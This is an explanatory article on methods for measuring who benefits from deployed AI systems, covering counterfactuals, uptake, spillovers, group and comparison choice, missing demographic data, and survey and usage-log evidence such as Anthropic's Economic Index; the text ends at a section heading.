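# Measuring who benefits from deployed AI systems

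## What it means to benefit from an AI system

Measuring who benefits from a deployed AI system means finding out whose work or life it has improved, by how much, and who has gained nothing. A deployed AI system is a model that people are using in some application, such as a chatbot that answers health questions, a tutoring program, or a tool that drafts letters for a housing office. The methods come mostly from economics, medicine and education, where researchers have long studied who benefits from job training, drugs and textbooks. Developers and outside auditors mostly test AI systems for the harm they could do, largely before release, and a good result on those tests doesn't show whether anyone benefits.

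A person's benefit from an AI system is the difference between how they fare with the system in use and how they would have fared without it. The benefit is negative if they would have fared better without it. Researchers call the situation without the system the counterfactual, and nobody observes it. Someone who takes a painkiller for a headache and feels better an hour later cannot know whether the headache would have gone away by itself. Similarly, a pupil whose marks rise after a term with an AI tutor cannot know whether they would have risen anyway. The counterfactual usually includes some alternative to the system. Without a chatbot, for example, most people would have searched the web or asked a friend.

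### The basic terms

A user operates the AI system, but non-users can also gain or lose from it. When a doctor dictates notes to an AI scribe, the doctor is the user and the patient is a non-user. The patient may get more of the doctor's attention, but the scribe may also record the wrong dose.

Uptake is the share of a group that uses the system, rather than the share that could use it. If everyone in a town is entitled to a library card and three in ten people borrow books, uptake is 30%.

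A treatment effect is the average change in an outcome caused by getting or using the system. The word "treatment" comes from medicine, but it can refer to any intervention. Suppose a school gives alarm clocks to half its pupils, chosen at random. Over the next term, those pupils are late on an average of four days each, and the others on six. The treatment effect is two fewer late days per pupil. Because the clocks were assigned at random, the pupils without them provide an estimate of the counterfactual. The effect is an average, so some pupils may not have benefited from their clocks.

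The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out scores are, and researchers use it as a common unit for gains on different tests. If marks on a driving-theory test average 40 with an SD of 5, a course that raises the average to 41 has an effect of 0.2 SD. If the marks follow a bell curve, that gain would move a candidate from the exact middle of the original group to ahead of about 58% of it. Comparing groups in SDs can mislead, because the same one-mark gain is a larger number of SDs in a group whose marks are closer together.

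A spillover is an effect of one person's use on somebody else. For example, an unvaccinated child is safer from measles in a class where most of the others are vaccinated. Spillovers can also be harmful, and when one person's gain is another person's loss, the effect is called displacement. A workshop on writing grant applications may help the people who attend it, but if the fund is fixed, any extra money they receive leaves less for other applicants.

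### Benefit per head of a group

These terms fit together in one formula:

**Benefit per head = (uptake × effect on users) + (share of non-users × spillover on them)**

A group's overall benefit is the average gain among its members who use the system, weighted by their share of the group, plus the average gain among those who don't, weighted by theirs. A group can therefore see little or no net benefit because hardly anyone in it uses the system, because using it does not help, or because losses among non-users cancel the gains.

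The formula comes from Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, a paper on experiments in which treating one person changes the outcomes of others nearby. They write it as

TCE(*p*) = *p* × ITT(*p*) + (1 − *p*) × SNT(*p*)

where *p* is the share of people offered the treatment, ITT the average effect on those people, SNT the spillover on the rest, and TCE the "total causal effect". Putting uptake in place of *p* turns a formula about offers into one about use. Their groups are villages or schools with no spillovers between them. Pensioners or night-shift nurses are not sealed off in that way, so for such groups both effects have to include what users outside the group do to them.

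Both effects are written with the *p* because they can change as use spreads. In Baird and colleagues' vaccination example, being vaccinated helps a person a great deal when few others are vaccinated, but hardly at all once herd immunity protects everybody. Similarly, an effect measured in a small pilot of an AI system may not hold when everyone has the system.

Both effects also need to be measured against the same baseline, a place where nobody has the system. Comparing users with non-users in the same place can be badly misleading. Baird and colleagues give the example of a job-training scheme that creates no jobs. The trainees find work more often than their untrained neighbours, so the scheme looks like a success, but it has only moved jobs from one group to the other and the total effect is zero.

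The formula has three unknowns: uptake, the effect on users, and spillovers. (The share of non-users is one minus uptake.) Adding up benefits across groups requires numbers for all three, but a study usually measures only one. A survey gives uptake. A randomised trial gives either the effect on users or the average effect of being offered the system, whether or not people take it up. The second figure already includes uptake, so multiplying it by uptake again would count uptake twice. Researchers most often leave out spillovers, which standard experimental designs do not capture and which can bias their results.

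### Why harm tests cannot reveal benefit

A typical harm test gives a model a set of prompts and counts how many answers are hateful, leak private data or treat one group worse than another. The tester compares the outputs with a standard of acceptable behaviour, usually before anybody depends on the system. The test doesn't track whether any person's situation improves, or estimate how that person would have fared without the system.

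A tutoring program could pass its tests by never insulting a pupil, leaking no data and making equally few mistakes for everyone. Those results would be the same no matter who used the program or benefited from it. If pupils ignore it, it helps nobody. If only pupils with a laptop and a quiet room use it, it may help only those already well placed.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared ten governance instruments, including the European Union's AI Act, the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. According to the paper, a product could fully satisfy those three and be of "no measurable benefit to anyone who uses it". The paper argues for a new certification scheme, and its authors scored the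 instruments themselves, so its grades deserve some caution. The finding about benefit is more reliable because it concerns what published documents require.

Research on social impact tends to have the same focus. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources. It looked for seven things, all of them harms or costs: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of data workers and content moderators. It excluded effects on inequality and employment because those depend on how people deploy a model. That limit is reasonable for a study of what developers can check in advance, but it means that evidence on benefit has to come from elsewhere. Even unequal performance, the item closest to the question of who benefits,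 concerns whether a model works less well for some groups, not whether those groups end up better off.

Measures in the academic literature on AI ethics also focus more on the model and its output than on how people interact with that output. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers, using searches that ran to 2023. Of these measures, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between user and output (a measure can count in more than one category). Beneficence, the principle that AI should do good, and six other principles together account for about a tenth of the measures. The review also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model or its output, to a harm that users later experienced. So even for harm, which most of the measures concern, the link to people's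 lives is weak.

A randomised experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, shows how far apart good outputs and actual benefit can be. They gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had a chatbot, while the control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

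Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that people using the models had, and the two groups did not differ significantly in deciding what to do next. The transcripts partly explain these results. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out needed information, and when a model did suggest the right condition, users often did not include it in their answer.

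The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which newer models overtook long ago, so the percentages should not be taken to describe chatbots at the end of 2026. The study's design is what matters here. The 94.9% figure measures accuracy, which is closer to benefit than anything a harm test measures, but it did not predict the results once people were involved, which emerged only through comparison with a control group.

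Model tests are even less useful for learning who is left out. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fairness in a model's outputs, fairness in the decisions an organisation makes with those outputs, and fairness across society, which includes who keeps access to better services. Outsiders can assess fairness across society only if the companies that supply and deploy AI disclose where and how people use it.

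One exception to the general neglect is the prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), in which assessors judge whether a system outperforms the status quo and other alternatives, and whether its good effects outweigh its bad ones given how both are distributed. But according to *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025), a position paper, even the research field devoted to socially useful AI lacks rigour in evaluating what its deployments achieve.

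### Utility for each user, goal and context

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, offer a definition that keeps people apart from the start. Their term is utility: the change in a stakeholder's capability to reach a goal through interaction with an AI system in a particular setting. In slightly shortened notation,

U(*u*, *G*, *D*, *t*) = C_after(*u*, *G*, *D*, *t*) − C_before(*u*, *G*, *D*, *t*)

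Here *u* is the stakeholder, *G* the goal, *D* the context of deployment and *t* the time of measurement. *C* is a list of indicators, such as the quality of decisions or how much a person remembers later. Each combination of stakeholder, goal and context has its own set of figures. Anyone who must make a single decision can weight the figures and add them up, but the paper treats that as a reporting step, because "aggregation is itself a form of concealment".

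They illustrate this with an invented company that is considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The vendor's evidence looks good, with a score of 89% on a standard coding test and tickets finished 32% faster. The made-up utility profile is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review.

Mondal and Bhardwaj describe utility as counterfactual, but they allow C_before to be either the person's ability before first using the system or the person's unassisted ability at the same later date. The first option isn't counterfactual, because it includes improvement that would have happened anyway, as when junior engineers gain a year's experience or pupils get older. Their four-stage procedure for measuring utility does include a comparison with people working alone, which would deal with much of this problem. Utility is also narrower than benefit, since it counts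 capability and leaves out, for instance, money or free time, and the phrase "through interaction" fits non-users poorly.

The paper also names three ways in which benchmarks (standard tests developers use to score their models) are misleading about how useful those models are.

*Proxy displacement* is the use of a convenient measure in place of the thing people care about, without evidence that the two are correlated. For example, a healthcare algorithm used the insurer's costs as its target instead of patients' need for care. Another example is scoring the coding assistant Copilot on whether its code works. About 40% of its completions contained a known type of security weakness, which those scores did not reflect.

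*Temporal collapse* is mistaking short-term or assisted performance for lasting ability. For example, students hand in more finished take-home work with ChatGPT, but it's unclear what they can do in an exam without it.

*Distributional concealment* happens when a good average hides a group that does badly. Personalised learning software can raise the average mark while weaker pupils gain much less than stronger ones. The healthcare algorithm is another example, because it enrolled too few Black patients.

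Mondal and Bhardwaj draw these failures from 28 deployment cases, according to their abstract (the body of the paper gives 25 in one place and 24 in another). Theirs is a position paper, and the cases illustrate its argument. They show that each failure can happen but not how often, since a system that did well on its benchmark and also helped people would not have been included. Several cases, such as a sepsis alarm and a score for predicting reoffending, do not involve generative AI, the paper's stated subject. Another is an inference from memory research from 2006 and 2011 about how AI summaries would plausibly affect learning. The three named failures are still a useful list of things to check.

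### What organisations record as benefits

The US government publishes an inventory in which federal agencies describe how they use AI and what benefits they expect. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, followed the inventory over three releases as it grew from 710 entries to 3,611. In the 2025 release, they ran a keyword search on 2,821 answers about benefits.

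| Benefit mentioned | Answers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | 1,260 | 44.7% |
| Accuracy or consistency | 424 | 15.0% |
| Safety or security | 173 | 6.1% |
| Access to services | 160 | 5.7% |
| Equity or fairness | 13 | 0.5% |

The rows add up to 72% of the answers, and one answer can fall in several rows, so at least 28% of the answers matched none of the keywords. The search also counts "faster" as efficiency whether the time saved belongs to an official or to somebody waiting for a disability payment, and it counts an answer about treating people equally as equity only if the answer uses a word beginning with "equit" or "fair". Das and colleagues also read several hundred entries closely and found that when agencies mentioned the public, they usually said the public would gain through efficiency, because quicker processing would mean quicker access.

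All of these are claims by the agencies themselves. The counts don't measure results, so an agency that wrote "efficiency" may have saved thousands of hours or none. In 2024, agencies had to report what they had done to detect and reduce significant disparities in performance across demographic groups, at least for uses that affected people's rights or safety. The 2025 questionnaire has no such question.

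## Choosing the groups, the outcomes and the comparison

Before an agency collects data on whether an AI system delivered the expected benefits, it has to list the people the system affects, divide them into groups, and choose what to measure for each group and what to compare the system with. Economists face much the same task when they judge a new road or a vaccination programme. Robinson, Hammitt and Adler (2018), in *Assessing the Distribution of Impacts*, point out that decision-makers want to know who gains, who loses and by how much, as well as a policy's total gain.

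### Listing the people affected

Suppose a broadband company gives its support staff an AI assistant that drafts replies to customers. The staff are the users, but the assistant can help or hurt at least five other groups.

| Affected party | In this example | What they probably care about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Support staff | Pay, strain, keeping the job |
| People the users serve | Customers with a fault | Whether the fault goes away, and how soon |
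| Co-workers | Engineers who visit homes | Fewer pointless visits |
| Competitors | Smaller broadband firms and their staff | Keeping customers and jobs |
| People who cannot or will not use the system | A blind support worker whose screen reader skips the drafts | Keeping up with colleagues on the same targets |
| Owners | Shareholders of the company and of the AI supplier | Profit |

Few evaluations have the budget to follow all six groups. Listing them all still helps, because the company then has to choose which groups to leave out and can report that choice. Non-users are the easiest to overlook because they don't appear in the assistant's logs.

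The list gets more complicated when an AI system represents one person and serves another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateEval*, consider agents that do work for clients on behalf of someone such as a programmer or a teacher. They distinguish the person the agent represents, the client who receives the work and the operator of the platform, and note that the client may also be represented by an agent. They propose reporting human effort and total cost separately from finished work, so that a good delivery rate doesn't hide hours of help from the programmer or the platform's staff. The paper is a proposal and has no data yet.

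### Choosing the groups

Customers can fare very differently from one another, and so can support staff. Income is the obvious way to group people if the concern is inequality, but many won't disclose theirs. Education is easier to ask about and, for most adults, rarely changes. Skill at the task bears more directly on how much help a user needs, and an employer may already have records of it from before the rollout. Comparing strong and weak performers shows whether a system narrows or widens the gap between them. Language and disability can determine whether someone can use a system at all, but "disability" covers people with little in common, and a tool that helps a dyslexic worker may be unusable for a blind one. Region is the easiest to record, since a postcode is enough, but it puts a bank manager in the same group as a cleaner who lives nearby.

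Nobody can use all of these characteristics at once. Six characteristics with three levels each make 729 combinations, which leaves about seven people per combination in a company of 5,000. It makes sense to keep the characteristics that could change a decision. If the broadband company is willing to pay for a Polish version or a repair to the screen-reader fault, it should compare people by language and disability.

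Evaluators should choose the groups before they see any results. If a system has no effect on anyone and an evaluator tests twenty separate groups, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear to gain or lose. A supplier could then publicise whichever group appeared to gain. Evaluators should also define the groups using facts from before the rollout. Sorting staff by how much they use the assistant, or studying only those who still work there a year later, lets the system's effects influence who is in each group.

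Evaluators should report how each group fares as well as the gap between groups. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that an audit can record a gain in fairness that came from making a model worse for everyone. For example, if waiting times rise from 30 to 32 minutes for disabled customers and from 20 to 28 for others, the gap shrinks from ten minutes to four even though everyone waits longer.

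### Choosing the outcomes

The broadband company probably already counts closed tickets, each of which records one customer's query. Suppose a support worker closes 40 tickets a day without the assistant. Thirty of those customers then have a working connection, and the other ten get in touch again. With the assistant, the worker closes 50 tickets a day, and 32 of those customers then have a working connection.

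The employer sees 25% more tickets closed, but bad answers raise that figure because each repeat contact opens a new ticket. The number of problems fixed has gone up by only 7%, and a customer's chance of a fix at the first attempt has fallen from 75% to 64%. The worker has ten more conversations a day for the same hourly wage, and more of them are with people annoyed at having to ask twice.

The simplest way to find out what a group cares about is to ask its members before the rollout. Naming one main outcome for each group in advance also helps, because testing many outcomes produces false alarms, just as testing many groups does.

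### Choosing the comparison

Changing the comparison can turn a benefit into a loss. Suppose the same company adds a night-time chatbot to its website, and 50 of every 100 customers who report a fault to it have a working connection by morning.

| What customers would have had without the chatbot | Working by morning, per 100 | Benefit of the chatbot, per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No night service | 20 | +30 |
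| The previous menu-driven tool | 45 | +5 |
| Night staff | 70 | −20 |

The correct row depends on what the company would otherwise have done. If it dismissed its night staff to pay for the chatbot, customers get fewer repairs, and an evaluator would have to weigh that loss against any saving on their bills. If it had no night service and no plans for one, customers have gained. A supplier has an interest in the weakest comparison, which is a good reason to settle the comparison in advance too.

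The right comparison can also differ between people who use the same system. Someone facing eviction who would otherwise have paid a solicitor may lose by relying on a chatbot, while a neighbour who couldn't have afforded one gains from the same answers. Comparing both with a solicitor, or both with no help, would misjudge the effect on one of them. Bean and colleagues avoided this problem in their medical experiment by letting each member of the control group choose what to use instead.

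### What three existing instruments do with benefits

Of three published instruments that deal with benefits, one is a design for measuring them and two record what somebody expects.

Mondal and Bhardwaj turn their definition of utility into a four-stage measurement procedure called SCU-GenEval (Stakeholder-Centered Utility Evaluation). They illustrate the stages with their invented company and its coding assistant, DevAssist.

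1. **Stakeholders and goals.** The company lists the people affected and what each group wants. For DevAssist these are senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the end users of the software.
2. **Constructs and indicators.** It decides which abilities matter and how to measure them. The DevAssist list includes speed, learning, security, teamwork and end users' trust, none of which the vendor's coding test measures.
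3. **Mechanisms of change.** It predicts how the system will alter those abilities over time. Junior engineers might, for instance, lose the ability to code unaided.
4. **Measurement.** It compares people working alone, the AI working alone and the two together, follows them over time, and reports each group separately.

Mondal and Bhardwaj want the company to register its groups, outcomes, comparisons and timetable before deployment, so that outsiders can check the results against the plan. They blame the lack of this first stage for the failure of the healthcare algorithm that targeted costs.

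The DevAssist example's list of groups leaves out owners, competitors and engineers who refuse to use the assistant. Its comparison with people working alone is also doubtful. The vendor's evidence includes a contest against the company's existing tool, which engineers without DevAssist would presumably keep using. Adding a comparison group that keeps the existing tool would fix this.

Mondal and Bhardwaj concede that the four stages take a lot of time, and they propose saving some of it with simulated users, such as a language model playing a junior developer under deadline pressure. The objection they take most seriously is that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the system under test. They therefore recommend calibrating simulated users against real deployment data first and never relying on them alone to establish a benefit, so fieldwork is still necessary.

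The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, offers something much quicker. The Responsible AI Lab's *A Framework for Evaluating AI Risks and Benefits*, which NFHA's research arm published in March 2026, describes an assessment of 60 questions in eight steps, meant mainly for housing, lending and insurance. The instructions from NFHA, which count 61 questions, label each one as a risk or a benefit and combine the points:

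**Score = (benefit points − risk points) / 2 + 69.5**

Scores run from 33 to 100. A score of 80 or more means the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, a score between 50 and 80 means the two are in balance, and a score below 50 means the risks may substantially outweigh the benefits. The middle band is lenient, since a system with 60 benefit points and 98 risk points scores 50.5 and counts as balanced. A single total also doesn't show who gets the benefits and who bears the risks, so a gain for a lender could offset a danger to borrowers.

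The Responsible AI Lab criticises other assessments for paying too little attention to whether a system improves on the status quo. But assessors answer the lab's own questions using documents such as model descriptions, policies and test results, and the score weighs "anticipated benefits" against the remaining risks. The instructions don't ask assessors to compare borrowers with and without the system. NFHA tells organisations to repeat the assessment about once a year and after major changes, so they could add actual results if they had collected them.

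The third instrument comes closest to the question of who benefits. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a short summary of an AI system's risks and benefits, designed for people without technical training. A row of boxes beside each benefit shows who mainly enjoys it: those who operate the system, those subject to it, or institutions and the environment. The sample card for a system that helps public servants allocate housing benefits lists better matching to applicants' needs, shorter waits and faster fraud detection, but it doesn't give the length of the waits with or without the system. A tick for "applicants" also groups families who get their money sooner with families wrongly flagged by a fraud alert.

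Bogucka and colleagues tested the card on 235 people, who each wrote emails supporting or opposing a proposed system. Two of the researchers rated the emails without knowing which document the writer had read. Emails from members of the public averaged 2.92 out of 5 when the writer had read the card and 1.91 when the writer had read a full report. The study is evidence that the card communicates claims well, but it cannot show whether the claims are true, because the systems were hypothetical.

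### When data on groups are missing

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows who belongs to which group. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, most institutions that run fairness audits have incomplete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to answer, or the records are inconsistent.

The law sometimes restricts the collection of data on group membership. In the US, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions for some mortgage and small-business reporting and for lenders testing their own compliance. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) explains that such limits were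 originally meant to stop lenders from discriminating deliberately. However, the data that would reveal a gap between groups would also help a lender that wanted to discriminate to create one. Lenders now also have less legal reason to look for gaps. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* describes a rule, in effect since 21 July 2026, that removed the "effects test", which had allowed challenges to lending policies over their results, whatever the lender intended.

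The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), by contrast, widened the range of AI developers and deployers that may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where strictly necessary and where other data would not suffice. They may not pass the data on, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias. For most of the newly included organisations, checking for bias is voluntary. The regulation doesn't name measuring benefits as a purpose, so a landlord who wants to know whether a repairs chatbot saves disabled tenants as much time as others would probably have to treat any difference as a possible bias, or ask the tenants for consent.

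An evaluator can fill the gap in three ways, each with its own error.

**Asking people** usually gives the best information on those who answer, but the others may differ from them. Suppose half of a chatbot's disabled users answer a survey. If those who answer save ten minutes each and the rest save two, the survey shows an average benefit of ten minutes when the true average is six.

**Linking records** means matching a system's users to files that already hold the characteristic, such as tax or health records. It avoids survey refusals, but it misses people who have moved, changed their name or never appeared in the files, and it sometimes matches the wrong person. Privacy rules may also prevent agencies from sharing the files. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) favours trusted third parties, which can link the records without showing an insurer anybody's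 race. The EU's ban on passing data on seems to prevent organisations that rely on its new rule from doing this.

**Inferring from area** needs no cooperation from anyone. The usual American method for inferring race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's address with their surname. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a neighbourhood's share of the country's Black population is three times its share of the white population. The weights are then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black, so the probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 1.2 / 1.8, or 67%. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) reports that the US government's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements names a version of this method.

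Wrong guesses about who belongs to which group tend to hide differences between the groups. Suppose a system saves one group ten minutes and another four. If a fifth of the people in each inferred group belong to the other, the apparent savings are 8.8 and 5.2 minutes, a difference of 3.6 minutes instead of six. This assumes the mistakes are random, but often they aren't. The method is likely to misclassify a Black family in a mostly white suburb, and that family may also be richer than average and gain more or less from the system. The measured difference can then be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. Inferring income from a postcode has a similar weakness, because it assigns the local average to rich and poor alike.

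An evaluator who has to infer which groups people belong to can ask a small sample of volunteers directly, and use their answers to estimate how often the guesses are wrong and for whom.

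## Measuring who has access and who uses the system

Once an evaluator knows who belongs to which group, they can measure each group's uptake, which depends partly on access. To use a chatbot, a person needs electricity, an internet connection, a device, a service that operates in their country, and enough skill to put a request into words.

In a hypothetical district of 1,000 adults, 800 have electricity, 400 of those have a usable connection, and 200 of those can read and write in a language the chatbot handles well. If 50 adults use the chatbot, uptake is 5% of the district but 25% of the people with access. An advertising campaign could add at most 150 users. The remaining 800 adults need power lines, a connection, schooling or a chatbot that works well in their language.

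People with access also have reasons for not using a system. Fortune (2026) reported on a poll of US workers, some of whom had AI tools available at work but did not use them. About a quarter of these non-users had tried AI at work and not found it helpful, and about a fifth did not feel prepared to use it effectively. Training might change the minds of the second group, but the first group may be right that AI doesn't help with their jobs. Some people use AI for one task but choose not to use it for another. A contract administrator in Maryland told Fortune that she uses AI weekly for mundane tasks but makes her own PowerPoint slides, a skill she had spent time learning.

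### Usage logs and surveys

Most evidence on uptake comes from the logs AI companies keep of activity on their own services and from surveys that ask a sample of the population about their AI use.

| What an evaluator wants to know | Company usage logs | Population survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often people use the system | Exact counts | Rough answers from memory |
| What they use it for | Detailed, from the conversations | Broad categories |
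| Users' income, education and sex | Usually missing | Included, if people answer |
| Who never uses the system | Missing | Included |
| Use of rival companies' systems | Missing | Included, if the survey asks |
| Differences between small places | Often measurable | Usually too few respondents |

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, publishes summaries of its logs as the Anthropic Economic Index. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, its consumer service. Claude sorted the conversations by task and purpose, and Anthropic published only aggregate results to protect users' privacy.

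For its June 2026 report, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 respondents' answers to their usage logs, which allowed a comparison of men's and women's use. But only 12% of these respondents were women, and roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment. Anthropic had also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. Women may have been less likely to answer, so their share of Claude's users could differ from 12%. The survey also didn't cover people who don't use Claude.

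### The Anthropic AI Usage Index

Large countries produce more conversations than small ones, so raw totals say little about how common use is. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, introduced an index that adjusts for this:

**Usage Index = place's share of Claude use / place's share of working-age people**

A country with 2% of the world's working-age people and 3% of all Claude conversations would have an index of 3 / 2 = 1.5. Its share of conversations is 50% larger than its share of working-age people. An index of 1 means the two shares are equal.

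In September 2025, Appel and colleagues reported an index of 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Singapore therefore produced about 17 times as many conversations per working-age person as India. But India ranked second to the United States in total use, with 5.8% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, according to Anthropic's brief on the country. The total is useful to a company looking for customers, but the index is a better guide to how many people might be left out.

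The index still doesn't measure uptake, because it counts conversations instead of people. If the invented country's 3% amounts to 30,000 conversations, they could come from 3,000 people who had ten each or from 15,000 people who had two each. The index is 1.5 either way, but uptake is five times as high in the second case. Anthropic says that sampling by user gave similar results to sampling by conversation. That is reassuring about the mix of tasks, but it doesn't make the index a count of users.

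The index also measures only relative use. If use per person doubled in India and tripled everywhere else, India's index would fall even though Indians were using Claude twice as much as before.

People in richer countries use Claude more. In the January 2026 report, a country with 1% higher GDP per person had about 0.7% higher use per person, so a country twice as rich would have about 1.6 times the use per person. Anthropic warns that the difference may be due to other conditions that go with higher income. It also suggests that free time, continuous internet access and the ability to pay affect what people in different countries use Claude for.

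People who use Claude in a low-use country often differ from the rest of the population. Appel and colleagues found that coding made up more than half of use in India but roughly a third worldwide, and in the January data, coursework's share of use was highest in the poorest countries. Programmers and students may be benefiting from Claude in a country where few other people have tried it, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the average user there is typical of the population.

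### Whether low-use places are catching up

Use has become more evenly spread within the United States but not across the world. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that the 20 countries with the highest use per person had 48% of worldwide use after adjusting for population, up from 45%. This adjustment appears to count each country once, whatever its size, so the figure measures inequality between countries and gives little indication of how many people live in the countries falling behind.

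The top five US states' share on the same measure fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026. Use differs between states largely because they have different mixes of jobs. In the January report, the share of workers in computing and mathematical occupations alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use between states.

Anthropic's forecasts of when usage will even out across states have been much less stable. In January it estimated two to five years, then revised this to five to nine years using February's data. Its model assumes that each state's proportional gap from the average shrinks by a constant fraction every three months. A simple comparison of August with November 2025 put that fraction at about 23%. However, random sampling error can also make the gaps appear to shrink. A state whose August sample happened to contain unusually many conversations will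 probably look lower in November even if nobody there has changed their habits.

To correct for sampling error in the logs, Anthropic predicted each state's August use from its mix of occupations, which that error doesn't affect. The estimated fraction fell to between 11% and 14%, and only one of the two corrected estimates differed significantly from no convergence, at a looser standard than researchers normally use. The states seem to be converging, but a few months of data aren't enough to predict when their levels of use will be equal. The June 2026 report covered other subjects, such as the times of day when people use Claude, so the February report has the most recent comparison of countries.

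### Who uses AI at work

Surveys can measure uptake directly, but the result depends on how much use counts as uptake. The polling company Gallup asked 23,717 employed US adults how often they used AI in their work, and The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* reports the results. Half used it at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week, and 13% daily. All three are reasonable definitions of uptake, so an evaluator has to choose one before comparing groups and apply it to all of them.

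Four surveys allow comparisons between groups of US workers. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 workers in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,533 people in the workforce in June 2026 for Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026). Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 employees from 2023 to early 2026. The fourth, a Gallup survey from August 2025, compared industries.

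| Survey | What counts as use | Higher-use group | Lower-use group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lazer and colleagues | At least monthly | Graduate degree: 74% | High school graduates: 30% |
| Groundwork Collaborative | At least monthly | White-collar: 54% | Blue-collar: 21% |
| Makridis | Frequent | Senior leaders: low 40s (%) | Staff who manage nobody: low 20s (%) |
| Gallup, August 2025 | At least a few times a year | Technology: 76% | Retail: 33% |

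In every row, the people who use AI more already tend to be better paid. Groundwork Collaborative also found that half of workers who earn under $50,000 and have no college degree never use AI at work, while 80% of college graduates use it at least occasionally.

Sampling error can't explain gaps this wide, but it could explain smaller ones. Groundwork Collaborative's margin of error is 2.7 percentage points for the whole sample. For a subgroup of 300 people it would be about six points, so a five-point difference between two such groups could be due to chance.

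How researchers recruit people also matters. Lazer and colleagues weighted a non-random online sample to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and race. But people who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with computers than others of the same age and education, and weighting can't fully correct for that. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes research that uses a nationally representative survey instead.

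Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) covers more than 17,000 workers and rates their jobs on pay, safety, prospects, influence over decisions and working hours. Of those who use AI at least weekly, 52% have what Gallup calls a quality job, against 32% of those who never use it. These percentages don't measure uptake, which would be the share of people with quality jobs who use AI.

Calculating what share of people with quality jobs use AI at least weekly takes two more figures. Gallup found that 41% of workers have quality jobs, and Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports from the same study that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly. Out of 1,000 workers, 280 use AI at least weekly, and about 146 of those have quality jobs. Since 410 of the 1,000 have quality jobs, roughly 36% of that group use AI at least weekly, compared with roughly 23%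 of everyone else.

Neither version shows that AI improved anyone's job. Jones (2026) points out in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are already more likely to hold quality jobs. More than 11,000 people took part in both years of the study, so Gallup could at least check whether jobs improved after people started using AI, though other things might have changed for them too.

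Makridis's panel shows where the growth in AI use came from, which a single survey can't. Frequent users rose from under 10% of employees in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026, but since 2024 this growth has come from occasional users becoming frequent ones, not from new people taking up AI. A company's logs would show rapid growth even though the people who had never used AI still weren't using it.

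The survey by Lazer and colleagues also gives a rough idea of how much of the inequality in gains comes from uptake. In the survey, 59% of workers with a graduate degree, but only 20% of high school graduates, say AI saves them at least an hour a week. Dividing these figures by each group's uptake shows that about 80% of users with a graduate degree and 67% of users who finished their education at high school report saving that much time. If high school graduates' uptake rose to 74% and two-thirds of users still reported saving that much time, 49% of high school graduates would report it, which would close 29 points of the 39-point gap.

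So unequal uptake seems to matter more here than unequal success among users. But the calculation uses self-reported hours saved, and assumes that non-users would do as well with AI as current users do. Many non-users may have jobs in which AI is of little use.

### Why longer-standing users get better results

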